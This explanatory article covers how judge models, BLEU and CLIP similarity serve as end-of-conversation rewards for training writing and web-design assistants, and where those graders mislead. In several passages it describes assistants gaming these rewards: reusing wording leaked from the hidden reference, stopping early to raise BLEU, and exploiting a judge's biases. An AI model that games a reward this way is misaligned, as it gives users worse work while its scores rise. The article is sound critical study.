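# Language-model judges as end-of-conversation graders for collaborative writing and design

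## How a finished document or design becomes a training reward

People use chat assistants built on large language models to write and design things, such as blog posts, personal statements and web pages, over several exchanges. Developers can train an assistant on whole conversations of this kind. When a conversation ends, a grader gives the finished product, called the *artifact*, a single score. Training then makes the behaviour that led to high scores more frequent. The score is called a *terminal reward* because it arrives only once, at the end. The grader is often another language model, called a *judge*, that developers have prompted to score artifacts or compare them. The assistant gets better at whatever the score measures, which may not be what the user wanted.

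### A goal the assistant cannot see

*COLLABLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) introduces its method for training collaborative assistants with the example of a person who wants a blog post about optimism. Suppose she runs a newsletter for people who have lost their jobs. She wants about 400 words, warm but not chirpy, with a story from her own life somewhere in the middle, but her first message asks only for a post on optimism. An assistant that has only learned to make its next reply look good will immediately write a generic essay. The *COLLABLLM* assistant asked about tone first and later suggested adding anecdotes, which takes an extra turn or two but brings the draft closer to what she wants.

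Few developers could afford to pay people to take part in the many conversations that training requires, so a *user simulator*, a language model playing the user, takes their place. Wu and colleagues give their simulator a published article from the website Medium and tell it that the user would be satisfied with this document. The prompt also tells the simulator to make vague demands early on, to make occasional mistakes, and not to copy from the article. The article is a *hidden target*, visible to the simulator and the grader but not to the assistant.

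The hidden goal can be much less detailed than a whole article. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) starts from logged conversations between real people and chatbots, and uses a language model to summarise what each person wanted. The simulator and the judges get that summary. A program can measure how closely a draft resembles an article, but it has little to measure against a short statement of intent, which limits the choice of grader.

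Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *SWEET-RL*, apply the same arrangement to code and web pages, with at most ten rounds of conversation per task. They concede that a real collaborator may have only a general idea of the product, but argue for assuming a fixed reference because it makes the simulation and the grading more reliable. That seems right, but the assumption doesn't fit the newsletter writer, who has no finished article in mind and would have been satisfied with many different posts.

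### Three sources for the number

Code is easy to grade. Zhou and colleagues run ten hidden unit tests, short programs that check a function's outputs, and convert the results into a reward of 1 or 0. A post about optimism can't be tested this way, because text can't be executed and two good posts may hardly share a sentence. Training on open-ended artifacts therefore needs a substitute for the correctness check.

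One substitute is *reference similarity*, a computed measure of how closely the artifact resembles the hidden target. Wu and colleagues extract the final document from the conversation and compare it with the Medium article using BLEU, which counts shared word sequences. Zhou and colleagues compare images of the finished and target web pages using CLIP, a model that turns pictures into lists of numbers. Both measures are repeatable and take little compute, but using them assumes that closeness to one satisfactory product is a fair stand-in for being satisfactory.

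The second substitute is a judge with a *rubric*, a written list of criteria. Suh and colleagues ask their judges to consider whether the response addresses the user's intent, gives useful and sufficient information, and is clear. The rubric describes each step of a scale from 0 to 10, starting with "completely unhelpful". Two judges each give a whole-number score, and the average is the reward for that conversation. The judges read the entire exchange and the summary of the user's goal, so they grade the help given along the way as well as the last draft.

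Using a judge's score as the reward has spread because it requires neither a test suite nor a reference. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes rubric scores as the way reinforcement learning moved from mathematics and coding to tasks such as creative writing. The paper models such a score as the sum of the response's true quality, the judge's biases (such as a preference for longer answers) and random noise, and training uses only that sum.

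People are the third source. Wu and colleagues had 201 participants write documents with an assistant over at least eight exchanges and then rate the result from 1 to 10. Each conversation cost $10 and lasted 28.4 minutes on average, including breaks. Training methods often need dozens of attempts at the same task. At 64 attempts, the number used by one well-known mathematics system, one pass over a single blog post would cost $640 and take about 30 hours of human time. Wu and colleagues, like Suh and colleagues, therefore train on automatic grades and have people test the results afterwards.

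Developers can also combine the sources. The reward in *COLLABLLM* is task success (measured by similarity for documents) plus a judge's score for how engaging the conversation was, minus a penalty for the amount of text the user has to read and write.

### From a grade to a changed assistant

A score of 7 does not by itself tell a training algorithm what to do. The assistant may earn 7 on this task every time, or it may usually earn 4. A common way to settle the matter is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics and which Suh and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both use with judges. The assistant attempts the same task several times, the grader scores every attempt, and the algorithm compares each score with the group's average:

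$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$, $A_i$ is the attempt's *advantage*, and the mean and standard deviation are taken over the group's rewards. Training raises the probability of the words in attempts with a positive advantage and lowers it for those with a negative advantage.

Suppose the assistant holds four conversations about the optimism post and the judge scores them 6, 7, 7 and 8. The mean is 7 and the standard deviation is about 0.71, so the advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41. Training makes the assistant's responses in the fourth conversation more likely and those in the first less likely. The basic version of GRPO gives every word of an attempt the same advantage, so if the fourth conversation contained a good question in its second turn and a weak closing paragraph in the final draft, both become more likely.

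Zhou and colleagues consider giving every turn the same grade the main obstacle to training on long conversations, so they train a second model that can see the hidden target to score each turn separately. Wu and colleagues, who use algorithms other than GRPO, simulate a few possible continuations after a reply and give the reply the average of the continuations' grades.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on these methods, describes a response's advantage as depending entirely on its value relative to the other responses in its group, which all come from the same prompt.

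Scoring every draft two points too high does no harm, because the subtraction removes the error. Wang and colleagues distinguish this kind of bias from one that raises some drafts' scores more than others, which remains after the subtraction and affects training.

Dividing by the standard deviation also makes small gaps between scores count as much as large ones. Scores of 6.9, 7.0, 7.0 and 7.1 produce the same advantages as above, even if a tenth of a point is just noise. If all four drafts score 7, the assistant learns nothing from the group, however good or bad the drafts were.

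The last consequence is that everything except the assistant's conduct should stay fixed within a group. Suh and colleagues gave their simulated users different temperaments, and an impatient user tends to produce lower grades than an easygoing one. If temperaments had varied within a group, an assistant could have received a lower grade just for drawing an impatient user, so they assign one temperament to all conversations in a group.

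During training, the judge has to rank several attempts by the same assistant at the same task, which is a narrower job than telling good writing from bad. The attempts may be quite alike.

### One draft at a time, or two

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes scoring one answer from comparing two. In *single-score grading*, which the paper calls "single answer grading", the judge gives one post about optimism a numerical score. In *pairwise comparison*, it picks the better of two posts or declares a tie.

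Scoring drafts individually takes fewer calls to the judge than comparing every pair. Eight drafts need eight scores but 28 comparisons, and 64 drafts need 2,016 comparisons. The verdict in a comparison can also depend on which draft comes first. When Zheng and colleagues swapped the order of two very similar answers, GPT-4 (OpenAI's strongest model at the time) gave the same verdict in only 65% of cases. They suggest judging each pair in both orders and counting a win only if the verdicts match, which doubles the number of calls.

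Zheng and colleagues note that single scores may miss subtle differences between two answers and may shift when developers replace the judge model. The shift matters less for GRPO training, as long as the same judge scores the whole group and the shift is uniform. Missing subtle differences is the more serious problem, because drafts in a group come from the same assistant and mostly differ in subtle ways.

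### What an agreement rate is worth

Researchers usually check a judge by comparing its verdicts with people's. The *agreement rate* is the share of cases in which the two match. It is easy to understand, but it can overstate how good the judge is, because two graders will match fairly often by chance.

Say a person and a judge each look at 100 drafts of the optimism post and decide which are ready to publish. Both are lenient, and each approves 80.

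| | Judge: ready | Judge: not ready |
|---|---|---|
| **Person: ready** | 65 | 15 |
| **Person: not ready** | 15 | 5 |

They agree on 70 drafts. But two graders who each approved 80 drafts at random, without reading a word, would agree on about 68: 64 that both approve (0.8 × 0.8) and 4 that both reject (0.2 × 0.2). *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. As *DeepSurvey* (2026) defines the terms, $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement that chance would produce given how often each grader uses each label:

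$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The example gives (0.70 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.06, so the judge's grades are almost no help in predicting the person's opinion. If both graders had approved half of the drafts, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 70% agreement would give a kappa of 0.40. *Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal* (2026) uses the customary scale from the statisticians Landis and Koch, in which values from 0.41 to 0.60 are moderate and values from 0.61 to 0.80 are substantial. Even a kappa of 0.40 falls just short of moderate on this scale.

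Correcting for chance agreement makes a large difference in practice. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) re-tested 21 judges on the question set of Zheng and colleagues and found that raw agreement exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 percentage points for every judge. The best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, matched the human label 85% of the time but had a kappa of 0.51. The paper attributes the gap to an even spread of verdicts across "A", "B" and "tie". That is hard to reconcile with the kappa formula, because an even spread would put chance agreement at 33%, whereas Gemini's figures imply about 69%. An uneven spread of labels seems a better explanation, though the measured gap is the same whichever explanation is right.

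A second yardstick is how often people agree with one another. If two careful readers of the optimism post agree only 65% of the time, a judge shouldn't be expected to agree with them 90% of the time. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) follows what it calls standard practice and counts a judge as reliable when its agreement with people is comparable to the agreement among people.

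That practice goes back to Zheng and colleagues, whose study made the judge method respectable. They wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions with one follow-up each, collected answers from six chat models, and asked 58 people, mostly graduate students, to say which of two answers was better. On the first question, with ties left out, GPT-4 agreed with the people 85% of the time, and the people agreed with one another 81% of the time. This is the source of the often-repeated claim that judges reach "over 80% agreement" with humans. But leaving out ties removes more than a third of the votes, reducing them from 1,343 to 859. With ties counted, agreement falls to 66% for GPT-4 and 63% for the people, where random verdicts would give 33%. GPT-4 still agreed with people as often as they agreed with one another, but both rates are well below the 80% usually quoted.

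Agreement also rose with the gap in quality between the two chat models, from about 70% when they were close to nearly 100% when one was far better. The attempts in a training group all come from a single assistant, so the lower figure is probably the better guide to how a judge performs there.

Chat answers also aren't long documents or designs. Only ten of the 80 questions concern writing. One asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, and its follow-up asks the model to rewrite the post so that every sentence starts with the letter A. This tests whether the model follows an instruction, but the post has no purpose that several rounds of revision could serve. The graders had not asked for the post and had no use for it. Zheng and colleagues also examined votes by people who had put their own questions to two chatbots. GPT-4 agreed with 87% of those votes when ties were excluded and 64% when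 they were included, but the sample held only single exchanges.

*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) limits the 80% figure to general chat and notes that agreement varies with the task and the human raters' expertise. Agreement can also depend on how several people's opinions are combined. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of judges in medical applications, cites one judge that agreed with at least one expert in 83% of cases but with the majority of the experts in 51%.

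## Grading a document by its overlap with a hidden article

People disagree about which of two posts is better, so no judge can agree with all of them. Grading a document by its similarity to a reference avoids this problem by fixing one good text in advance. Wu and colleagues grade documents this way in *COLLABLLM* and also use a judge to score the conversation.

### Counting shared phrases

Their measure, BLEU, comes from machine translation. A program cuts the draft into overlapping sequences of one, two, three and four words and works out what share of each also occurs in the reference text. Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025), who trained chat models with BLEU in *BLEUBERI*, give the formula:

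$$\text{BLEU} = BP \cdot \exp\left(\sum_{n=1}^{4} w_n \log p_n\right)$$

Here $p_n$ is the share of the draft's $n$-word sequences that match the reference. The weights $w_n$ are normally a quarter each, so the second factor is the geometric mean of the four shares. The brevity penalty $BP$ equals 1 if the draft is longer than the reference and $\exp(1 - r/c)$ otherwise, where $c$ is the draft's length and $r$ is the reference's. A draft half as long as the reference keeps 37% of its score. Without the penalty, an assistant could get a full score by writing a single four-word phrase from the article.

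Suppose the reference is the sentence "Optimism helps people recover from setbacks", and the draft is "Optimism helps people recover from illness". The draft matches 5 of 6 single words, 4 of 5 pairs, 3 of 4 triples and 2 of 3 four-word sequences. These fractions multiply to 1/3, and the fourth root of 1/3 is about 0.76. The two sentences are equally long, so there is no length penalty.

"Hopeful people bounce back faster after failure" means nearly the same as the reference but shares only the word "people" with it. It has no matching word pairs, and a zero in any of the four shares makes the whole score 0. Chang and colleagues use smoothing, which replaces such zeros with small numbers. If the program adds one to the numerator and denominator of every fraction, the paraphrase scores 0.19, still below the sentence about illness at 0.81. "Optimism never helps people recover from setbacks"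 contradicts the reference but scores 0.64 without smoothing.

A full-length article contains enough common phrases that drafts rarely score zero. But a draft still gets a higher BLEU score if it uses the article's words in the same order.

### From a Medium article to a reward

Wu and colleagues summarised 100 Medium articles as writing tasks. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, played the user and could see both the summary and the article. The simulated writer in *SimulatorArena* (2025) instead has a document type, a stated goal and some pre-writing notes. This is closer to how people start writing, but BLEU can't be used because there is no finished text to compare the result with.

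The reward for a conversation combines the final document's BLEU score with two other terms:

$$R = \text{BLEU} - \min(\lambda \cdot \text{tokens},\, 1) + R_{\text{judge}}$$

The middle term penalizes length, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). For documents, λ is 0.0001, so the penalty is 0.2 at 2,000 tokens and stops growing at 10,000. Wu and colleagues set λ five times higher for code and mathematics. Documents vary a lot in length, and at the higher rate many conversations would reach the cap.

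The last term is a judge's score between 0 and 1 for how interactive the assistant was. In the judge's prompt, the top level is for an assistant that "asks all relevant questions", the middle level is for one that asks some, and the bottom level is for one that asks few. None of the levels includes a deduction for needless questions.

### How a question earns credit

An assistant that answers the first message with a question has produced no document yet, so its BLEU score at that point is zero, while one that immediately writes a generic essay scores above zero. Grading each reply as it arrives would therefore teach the assistant not to ask questions.

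This is why Wu and colleagues grade a reply by its simulated continuations. They run three, each up to two turns long, and average the rewards:

$$MR(m_j) = \mathbb{E}\left[R(\text{history} + m_j + \text{simulated continuation})\right]$$

Here $m_j$ is the assistant's reply at turn $j$ and $MR$ is the paper's multiturn-aware reward. Suppose the assistant asks the newsletter writer who her readers are, and the drafts in the three continuations score 0.30, 0.34 and 0.35. If it writes an essay straight away, the revised essays score 0.24, 0.24 and 0.27. On document quality alone, the average reward is 0.33 for the question and 0.25 for the essay, although the essay was ahead at first. A question that improves the document only four turns later gets no credit for that improvement.

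The paper's best results come from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of replies where one has a higher reward, and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which learns from the rewards themselves. In the document conversations that the team generated for training, preferred replies had an average reward of 0.312 and rejected ones 0.246, a small difference.

To test whether looking ahead matters, Wu and colleagues trained document assistants on six rewards. Three graded each reply immediately, using a judge's helpfulness score, BLEU alone, or the full formula. The other three applied the full formula after one, two or three simulated turns. Looking ahead gave higher BLEU, shorter conversations and higher interactivity scores, and two turns offered the best balance between results and computation. But none of the rewards combined looking ahead with BLEU alone, so the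 experiment doesn't show whether the interactivity judge helps produce better documents.

A coding example from the same paper shows why immediate grades go wrong. A user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. One reply writes the function immediately, with unrequested steps such as removing common words. The other first asks about the user's setup and preferences. The helpfulness judge rated the first reply higher because it looked more complete. The correctness check gave both zero, because the first was wrong and the second contained no solution. With two or three simulated turns, the second reply earned a much higher reward than the first.

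### Which part of the reward moved

The base model in these tests was Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta. Wu and colleagues also tested it when prompted to ask clarifying questions. The table multiplies interactivity by 100, as papers usually do with BLEU. Its last column applies the reward formula to the average test results.

| Assistant | BLEU | Tokens | Interactivity | Implied reward |
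|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 32.2 | 2,490 | 46 | 0.53 |
| Base model, proactive prompt | 35.0 | 2,180 | 62 | 0.75 |
| Trained with PPO | 38.5 | 2,000 | 78 | 0.97 |
| Trained with online DPO | 36.8 | 2,000 | 92 | 1.09 |

Online DPO raised the implied reward by about 0.56 over the base model. Interactivity, the judge's rating of the conversation, accounts for 0.46 of that, or more than four-fifths, while BLEU and the saving in tokens contribute about 0.05 each. PPO produced documents closer to the articles, but online DPO has the higher reward because its 14-point lead in interactivity easily outweighs its 1.7-point deficit in BLEU.

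A proactive prompt also achieved much of the BLEU gain without training. The paper's abstract reports 18.5% higher task performance than the baselines, but that is an average over documents, code and mathematics. For documents alone, online DPO improved on the proactive prompt by 5%.

A difference of a point or two in BLEU may also be due to chance. In *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) applied the *COLLABLLM* method to a different small model, Google's Gemma-3-4B, and repeated each experiment three times. The base model scored 32.2 with a standard deviation of 1.5, and the trained model scored 33.1 with a standard deviation of 0.4. The 0.9-point gain is smaller than the base model's standard deviation. The replication used offline DPO, which learns from conversations generated in advance. Wu and colleagues found that offline DPO scored 36.4,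 slightly below the online variant, but they don't report the spread between runs.

The simulated user also affects the result. When Wang, Yuan and colleagues trained their assistant in live conversations with an ordinary prompted simulator, BLEU fell to 26.1, well below the untrained model, and the assistant's output grew from 2,470 to 4,000 tokens. With a simulator that they had first trained on example conversations, BLEU reached 34.6. They attribute the first result to simulators that accept bad drafts too readily. This explanation is incomplete, because the reward was BLEU, which a simulated user's approval can't directly raise. The assistant may instead have come to depend on patterns in one simulator's behaviour that another didn't share. The better simulator was trained on conversations in which a larger language model played the user, so it wasn't modelled on people either.

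The same paper criticizes prompted simulators for giving away the reference answer too early, which is a particular danger with BLEU. Scores in the thirties are high for open-ended writing. In an example from Chang and colleagues, an answer with the right figure for the world's population in 2000 scored only 0.18 against a reference answer to the same question. Two people writing separately about optimism would probably share even less wording. The simulated users in *COLLABLLM* may be passing on some of the article's wording despite the instruction not to copy. An assistant that reuses that wording gets a higher score without writing a better post.

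### What people thought of their own documents

The study with 201 participants is more informative about real help, since gains measured with simulated users may not carry over to people. Wu and colleagues recruited the participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each participant received a document type (blog post, creative writing or personal statement) and chose a topic from a list. They answered at least six preparatory questions and then wrote the document with one of three anonymous assistants: the base model, the base model with the proactive prompt, or the trained model. Wu and colleagues asked for 200 to 500 words and told participants to share their notes gradually, so participants began with rough ideas. The grading did not use a hidden article.

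People who used the trained assistant rated their documents 8.50 out of 10 on average. Of these users, 56.9% gave their document 9 or 10, compared with 39.3% of those who used the base model. The abstract's claim that the method increased user satisfaction by 17.6% apparently comes from the difference between those shares, which is 17.6 percentage points.

The average ratings are much closer. According to Microsoft Research's account of the project, the trained assistant beat the best baseline by 0.12 points on document quality and 0.14 on the interaction. The published percentages are consistent with groups of 58 and 61 people. If individual ratings typically vary by about a point, chance could easily produce a gap of 0.12 between groups this size. The difference in top ratings is stronger evidence, at about two standard errors, but still borderline.

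With the base model, 88.5% of people already rated their document at least "good", which left little room to detect an improvement. With the trained assistant, 91.4% did. Participants were also grading documents they had just spent many minutes producing, and each saw only one assistant's work, so they had nothing to compare it with. Nobody else read the documents to check whether the blog posts were effective.

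The study found that people finished 10.4% faster with the trained assistant than with the base model, a difference of about two minutes, and 15.6% faster than with the proactive prompt. Ratings of the interaction fell between the sixth and ninth turns for the base model but rose for the other two.

The participants' comments help explain the scores. One person complained that the base model "just agreed with me on pretty much everything". Another said the proactively prompted model kept repeating its questions, although the interactivity judge had scored it well above the base model. Users praised the trained assistant for making them think of things they hadn't considered. But one had to repeat information, and the rubric does little to discourage this because it rewards asking questions.

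### Dividing an overlap score among turns

Most of the improvement in *COLLABLLM* came from the interactivity judge, which makes it hard to tell how well BLEU works by itself. *Implicit Turn-wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) removed that judge. Its method, ITPO, uses 500 Medium articles, conversations of up to five turns, and a reward of BLEU minus a length penalty. The simulated user works from a summary of the article.

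ITPO trains a second language model alongside the assistant to estimate how much each turn contributed to the final score. For each token in a turn, it compares the probability this second model assigns with the probability a frozen reference model assigns, then adds up the logarithms of the ratios to get the turn's score. Training adjusts the second model until the sum of the turn scores predicts the BLEU score of the whole conversation.

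A variant called Norm-ITPO converts the turn scores into shares of the final reward:

$$w_k = \frac{\exp(s_k/\eta)}{\sum_j \exp(s_j/\eta)}$$

Here $s_k$ is the score of turn $k$, $w_k$ is its share of the reward, and $\eta$ controls how unequal the shares are. Wang, Chen and colleagues set $\eta$ to 0.4. If three turns score 0.4, 0 and 0, the first receives 58% of the reward and the others 21% each. With a final BLEU of 0.40, the rewards are about 0.23, 0.08 and 0.08. A useful early question can therefore receive more reward than a routine revision, even though only the final document is graded.

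In one of the alternatives tested, a judge reads the conversation and the target document and assigns each turn's share of the credit. This is much safer than using the judge to grade, because BLEU fixes the total. An assistant that gets the judge to favor one turn only reduces the credit for its own other turns.

The table gives BLEU scores for document writing with a small assistant model, Qwen2.5-3B, which scored 25.0 before training. RLOO, a method similar to GRPO, compares each conversation with the average of the others in its group.

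| How the final score reaches the turns | BLEU with RLOO | BLEU with GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Every turn receives the full score | 37.4 | 39.3 |
| Random shares | 37.8 | 38.5 |
| A judge assigns shares | 42.3 | 42.5 |
| Learned scores for each token | 41.0 | 39.5 |
| ITPO | 44.6 | 44.6 |
| Norm-ITPO | 44.8 | 42.8 |

Using the judge's shares raised BLEU by three to five points compared with giving every turn the full score. ITPO scored higher still, and combining Norm-ITPO with PPO produced the highest score, 45.2. Random shares barely helped, so the gain depends on which turns get the credit. The table doesn't show how much scores varied between training runs, and some of the smaller gaps are no larger than the spread that Wang, Yuan and colleagues found on a similar task.

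Three experts chose the best and worst turns in 32 conversations to check the credit assigned to each turn against human opinion. Norm-ITPO's scores matched 48 of the 64 choices, and Gemini 3.0 Pro, a large Google model, matched 58. Random guessing would match about 16. A strong judge can therefore identify good turns more reliably than ITPO, but calling one throughout training would be slow and expensive, so the training comparison used a smaller model as the judge.

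Even when every turn received the full score, GRPO training raised BLEU by more than 12 points. It also cut the assistant's output from about 2,400 tokens per conversation to about 360, which is hardly enough for one short draft and a question. Surplus text lowers BLEU by adding phrases that don't match, so part of the gain may come from stopping sooner rather than from understanding the user better. When GRPO instead used the judge's division of the score among turns, the assistant wrote about 1,060 tokens. After the length penalty, the result was no better than with the undivided score (37.2 against 37.3).

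Wang, Chen and colleagues also try to keep the assistant from scoring points by copying what the simulated user has revealed. They have a language model extract the final document and instruct it to leave out any content or facts that the user provided. If the assistant only asked questions, the extractor must return an empty text. Taken literally, the ban on user-provided content would also remove the story from the newsletter writer's own life, which is one of the few things she definitely wants in her post.

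### One article in place of many

Besides being repeatable, BLEU is fast. Chang and colleagues found that it can score answers up to 48 times faster than an 8-billion-parameter *reward model* (a network trained on human preferences). Flattery also doesn't raise its scores, since a closing line that tells the user how well the post meets her needs counts as unmatched text.

Overlap with a reference can track human preferences fairly well. Chang and colleagues took about 900 pairs of chatbot answers that people had voted on and compared each answer with references written by other language models. With five references per question, the overlap score BLEU picked the answer people preferred 74.2% of the time. Two strong reward models did so 76.7% and 77.6% of the time, and always choosing the longer answer did so 65.1% of the time. When they trained a model on BLEU instead of on a reward model,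 the results on creative tasks were almost identical (66.7 against 67.2), although a language-model judge graded those tasks.

That success depends on good references. With a single reference from a strong model, agreement was still above 72%. With one from a very weak model, it dropped to 60.9%, worse than choosing the longer answer. The references also answered the same complete question the chatbots received. Factual questions often have a right answer, and good replies to them will share names, numbers and headings.

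An article about optimism is a different kind of reference, because it may be excellent and still share few phrases with the post the newsletter writer needs. If one draft in a training group is warm, runs to 400 words and includes her story, while another happens to open much like the Medium article, BLEU will probably score the second higher. Training will then make drafts like the second more likely.

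A developer could improve the grader somewhat by commissioning several different articles from each summary, because BLEU accepts a phrase that occurs in any of the references. BLEU's agreement with people rose as Chang and colleagues added more references. Five articles would still cover only a small part of what could satisfy a writer with no finished text in mind.

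## Grading a web page by its resemblance to a hidden design

Text-comparison measures such as BLEU work badly for web pages. Si, Zhang and colleagues (2024) note in *Design2Code* that programmers can produce the same page from quite different code, and that a small difference in the code can completely change how the page looks. They compare screenshots instead. Zhou and colleagues do the same in the design half of ColBench, the set of tasks they used to train and test assistants with their method, SWEET-RL.

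### Ten rounds of spotting differences

A ColBench design task starts with a short description. One in the test set describes a playful page for a creative agency, with a diagonal grid pattern, a logo in the top left corner, a prominent button and bright colours. The hidden target is a page from WebSight, a collection of synthetic web pages. ColBench has 10,000 of these tasks for training and 500 for testing.

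In each round the assistant writes a page of about 100 lines of HTML, and a browser renders it. The simulated user, a model that accepts images, compares the result with the hidden page and describes the differences. The assistant then revises its page and must submit a final version within ten rounds.

These rules give the assistant little chance to find out what the page is for. According to its prompt, the user responds only to the rendered picture and not to questions, so it can't find out by asking whether, for example, the agency's clients mostly visit on their phones. The prompt also requires the same stock photograph for every image, so choosing suitable pictures isn't part of the job. The remaining task is to make the page look like the hidden design, with help from a user who can see both.

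### From two screenshots to one number

The reward comes from CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on millions of pictures from the internet and the text that accompanied them. CLIP turns a picture or a caption into a list of numbers called an *embedding*. Training pushed the embeddings of matching pictures and captions together and those of mismatched ones apart. Pictures that people would caption similarly therefore tend to have similar embeddings.

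An embedding works like an arrow in a space with many dimensions. *UICopilot* (2025), which also grades pages with CLIP, explains that the cosine of the angle between two arrows measures how alike the images are:

$$\text{similarity}(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the embeddings of the two screenshots, $a \cdot b$ is the sum of the products of their matching entries, and $\|a\|$ is the length of $a$. If the embeddings had only two entries, (3, 4) and (4, 3), the sum would be 24 and both lengths would be 5, so the similarity would be 24/25, or 0.96. An exact copy of the hidden page scores 1. Zhou and colleagues use this similarity, a number from 0 to 1, as the terminal reward.

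All web pages look somewhat alike, so even a failed page can get a high score. Si and colleagues gave models screenshots of 484 real pages to reproduce and measured the results in several ways. One measure, *block-match*, is the share of the text blocks' total area that the two pages have in common. Some of the averages, out of 100, were:

| Model | Block-match | CLIP similarity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93.0 | 90.4 |
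| Gemini 1.0 Pro Vision | 80.2 | 84.4 |
| LLaVA 1.6-7B | 50.4 | 84.6 |
| DeepSeek-VL-7B | 39.7 | 84.5 |
| Idefics2-8B, after revising its own page | 12.3 | 78.4 |

The last model reproduced almost none of the page's content, yet its CLIP score is only 12 points below GPT-4o's. The three models in the middle have almost identical CLIP scores, although one reproduced twice as much of the content as another. ColBench's averages are lower and more spread out, from about 62 to 78, so its scores may separate pages somewhat better.

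### What survives at 224 pixels

ColBench uses a small version of CLIP, ViT-B/32, which divides an image into squares of 32 by 32 pixels. Its standard input is 224 by 224 pixels, or 49 squares. Si and colleagues use the same version and squash every screenshot to fit. For a screenshot of 1,280 by 720 pixels, each square then covers about 183 by 103 pixels of the original, enough for a whole button. Ordinary 16-pixel text shrinks to five pixels tall, with letters one or two pixels wide.

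Large headings, photographs and bands of colour remain visible at the embedding model's input size, but body text turns into a grey texture. The embedding can hardly register a spelling mistake, a wrong price or placeholder Latin. Pale grey text on a white background becomes a slightly paler texture, even if many visitors couldn't read the original. These limits follow from the input size, but only measurement could show how much a particular defect changes the score.

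Si and colleagues exclude text from the CLIP comparison by painting over all the text they detect, and they grade its wording, position and colour separately. ColBench's reward keeps the CLIP similarity but drops the separate text measures.

Other qualities don't appear in a screenshot at any resolution. A button looks the same whether it opens a form or does nothing. A screenshot also doesn't show where the links lead, whether the page fits on a phone, or whether it works with a blind visitor's screen reader. Models are weakest at behaviour. In *WebVR* (Dai, Lai and colleagues, 2026), 19 models rebuilt pages from screen recordings, and a judge checked the results against detailed rubrics. The models averaged 73 out of 100 on overall appearance but only 38 on interaction and motion.

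### The claim that CLIP was the best metric

Zhou and colleagues justify their reward by calling CLIP similarity the best metric that earlier work had found for this kind of design, citing *Design2Code* by Si and colleagues. But *Design2Code* does not rank CLIP first and recommends using it together with the detailed measures.

Their evidence comes from 100 pages. Five people looked at each pair of generated pages and chose the one that was more similar to the original. Si and colleagues then fitted a statistical model, a logistic regression, that predicted the majority's choice from the differences between the two pages on all five measures. It was right 79.9% of the time on pages it hadn't been fitted to. The weights show how much each measure contributed when the others were held fixed:

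| Measure | Weight |
|---|---|
| Position of matching blocks | 0.76 |
| Block-match | 0.74 |
| CLIP similarity | 0.49 |
| Colour | 0.35 |
| Wording | −0.35 |

CLIP ranks third of the five measures. A one-unit lead in CLIP on the normalised scale multiplied the odds of winning by about 1.6, compared with 2.1 each for position and block-match. The standard errors are around 0.14, so the order of the top three is uncertain. The 79.9% figure is for all five measures together, and CLIP alone may do worse.

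CLIP matched people's preference in one case where block-match did not. Both people and CLIP ranked the pages of WebSight VLM-8B above those of Design2Code-18B, although WebSight VLM-8B reproduced much less of the content (55.9 against 78.5 on block-match). Si and colleagues think people paid attention to layout and colour and neglected the text, and they warn against treating such preferences as a definitive measure of quality. The warning also applies to CLIP, since agreement with people who may have neglected the text is weak evidence that it grades pages well.

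Later tests have had mixed results. *FullFront* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared CLIP's ranking of models with the ranking from people's ratings, using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation averaged 0.89 over four coding tasks but was 0.73 on the task most like ColBench's, writing a page from a text description. It fell to 0.31 when Sun and colleagues repeated that task with six models on a second set of pages. A correlation over six models is imprecise, but a judge rating the same pages against the originals reached 0.83.

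Even the higher figures don't establish much about a training reward. The people in this study rated how closely a page reproduced the original, not whether it was good. They compared still images, so the correlation of 0.99 on a task about interactive pages can't show that CLIP detects a working button. The figures also concern the ranking of different models, not of one assistant's attempts.

Researchers still use CLIP, though less often on its own. *UI2Code^N* (2025) reports it beside separate scores for blocks, text, position and colour, and adds a judge that looks at the rendered page. *Vision2Code* (2026) compared CLIP and several other measures with the average ratings of four people on 180 examples from various image-to-code tasks. Scores from a judge with a rubric written for the kind of image agreed best with the people's ratings. But judges aren't uniformly reliable. In *WebMMU*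 (2025), a judge's scores for pages built from mockups had an average correlation of only 0.43 with people's scores.

### How 0.8 points became 5.4

Zhou and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, the same small model that Wu and colleagues used for documents. *Rejection fine-tuning* trains it to imitate its successful conversations. *Multi-turn DPO* applies DPO to pairs of whole conversations, without asking which replies helped. The results on the 500 test pages were:

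| Assistant | CLIP similarity | Win rate against GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, single turn | 63.1 | 13.6% |
| GPT-4o, single turn | 68.6 | 23.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, in conversation | 72.4 | 33.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, in conversation | 73.7 | 39.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rejection fine-tuning | 75.2 | 38.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, multi-turn DPO | 76.9 | 42.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SWEET-RL | 77.7 | 48.2% |
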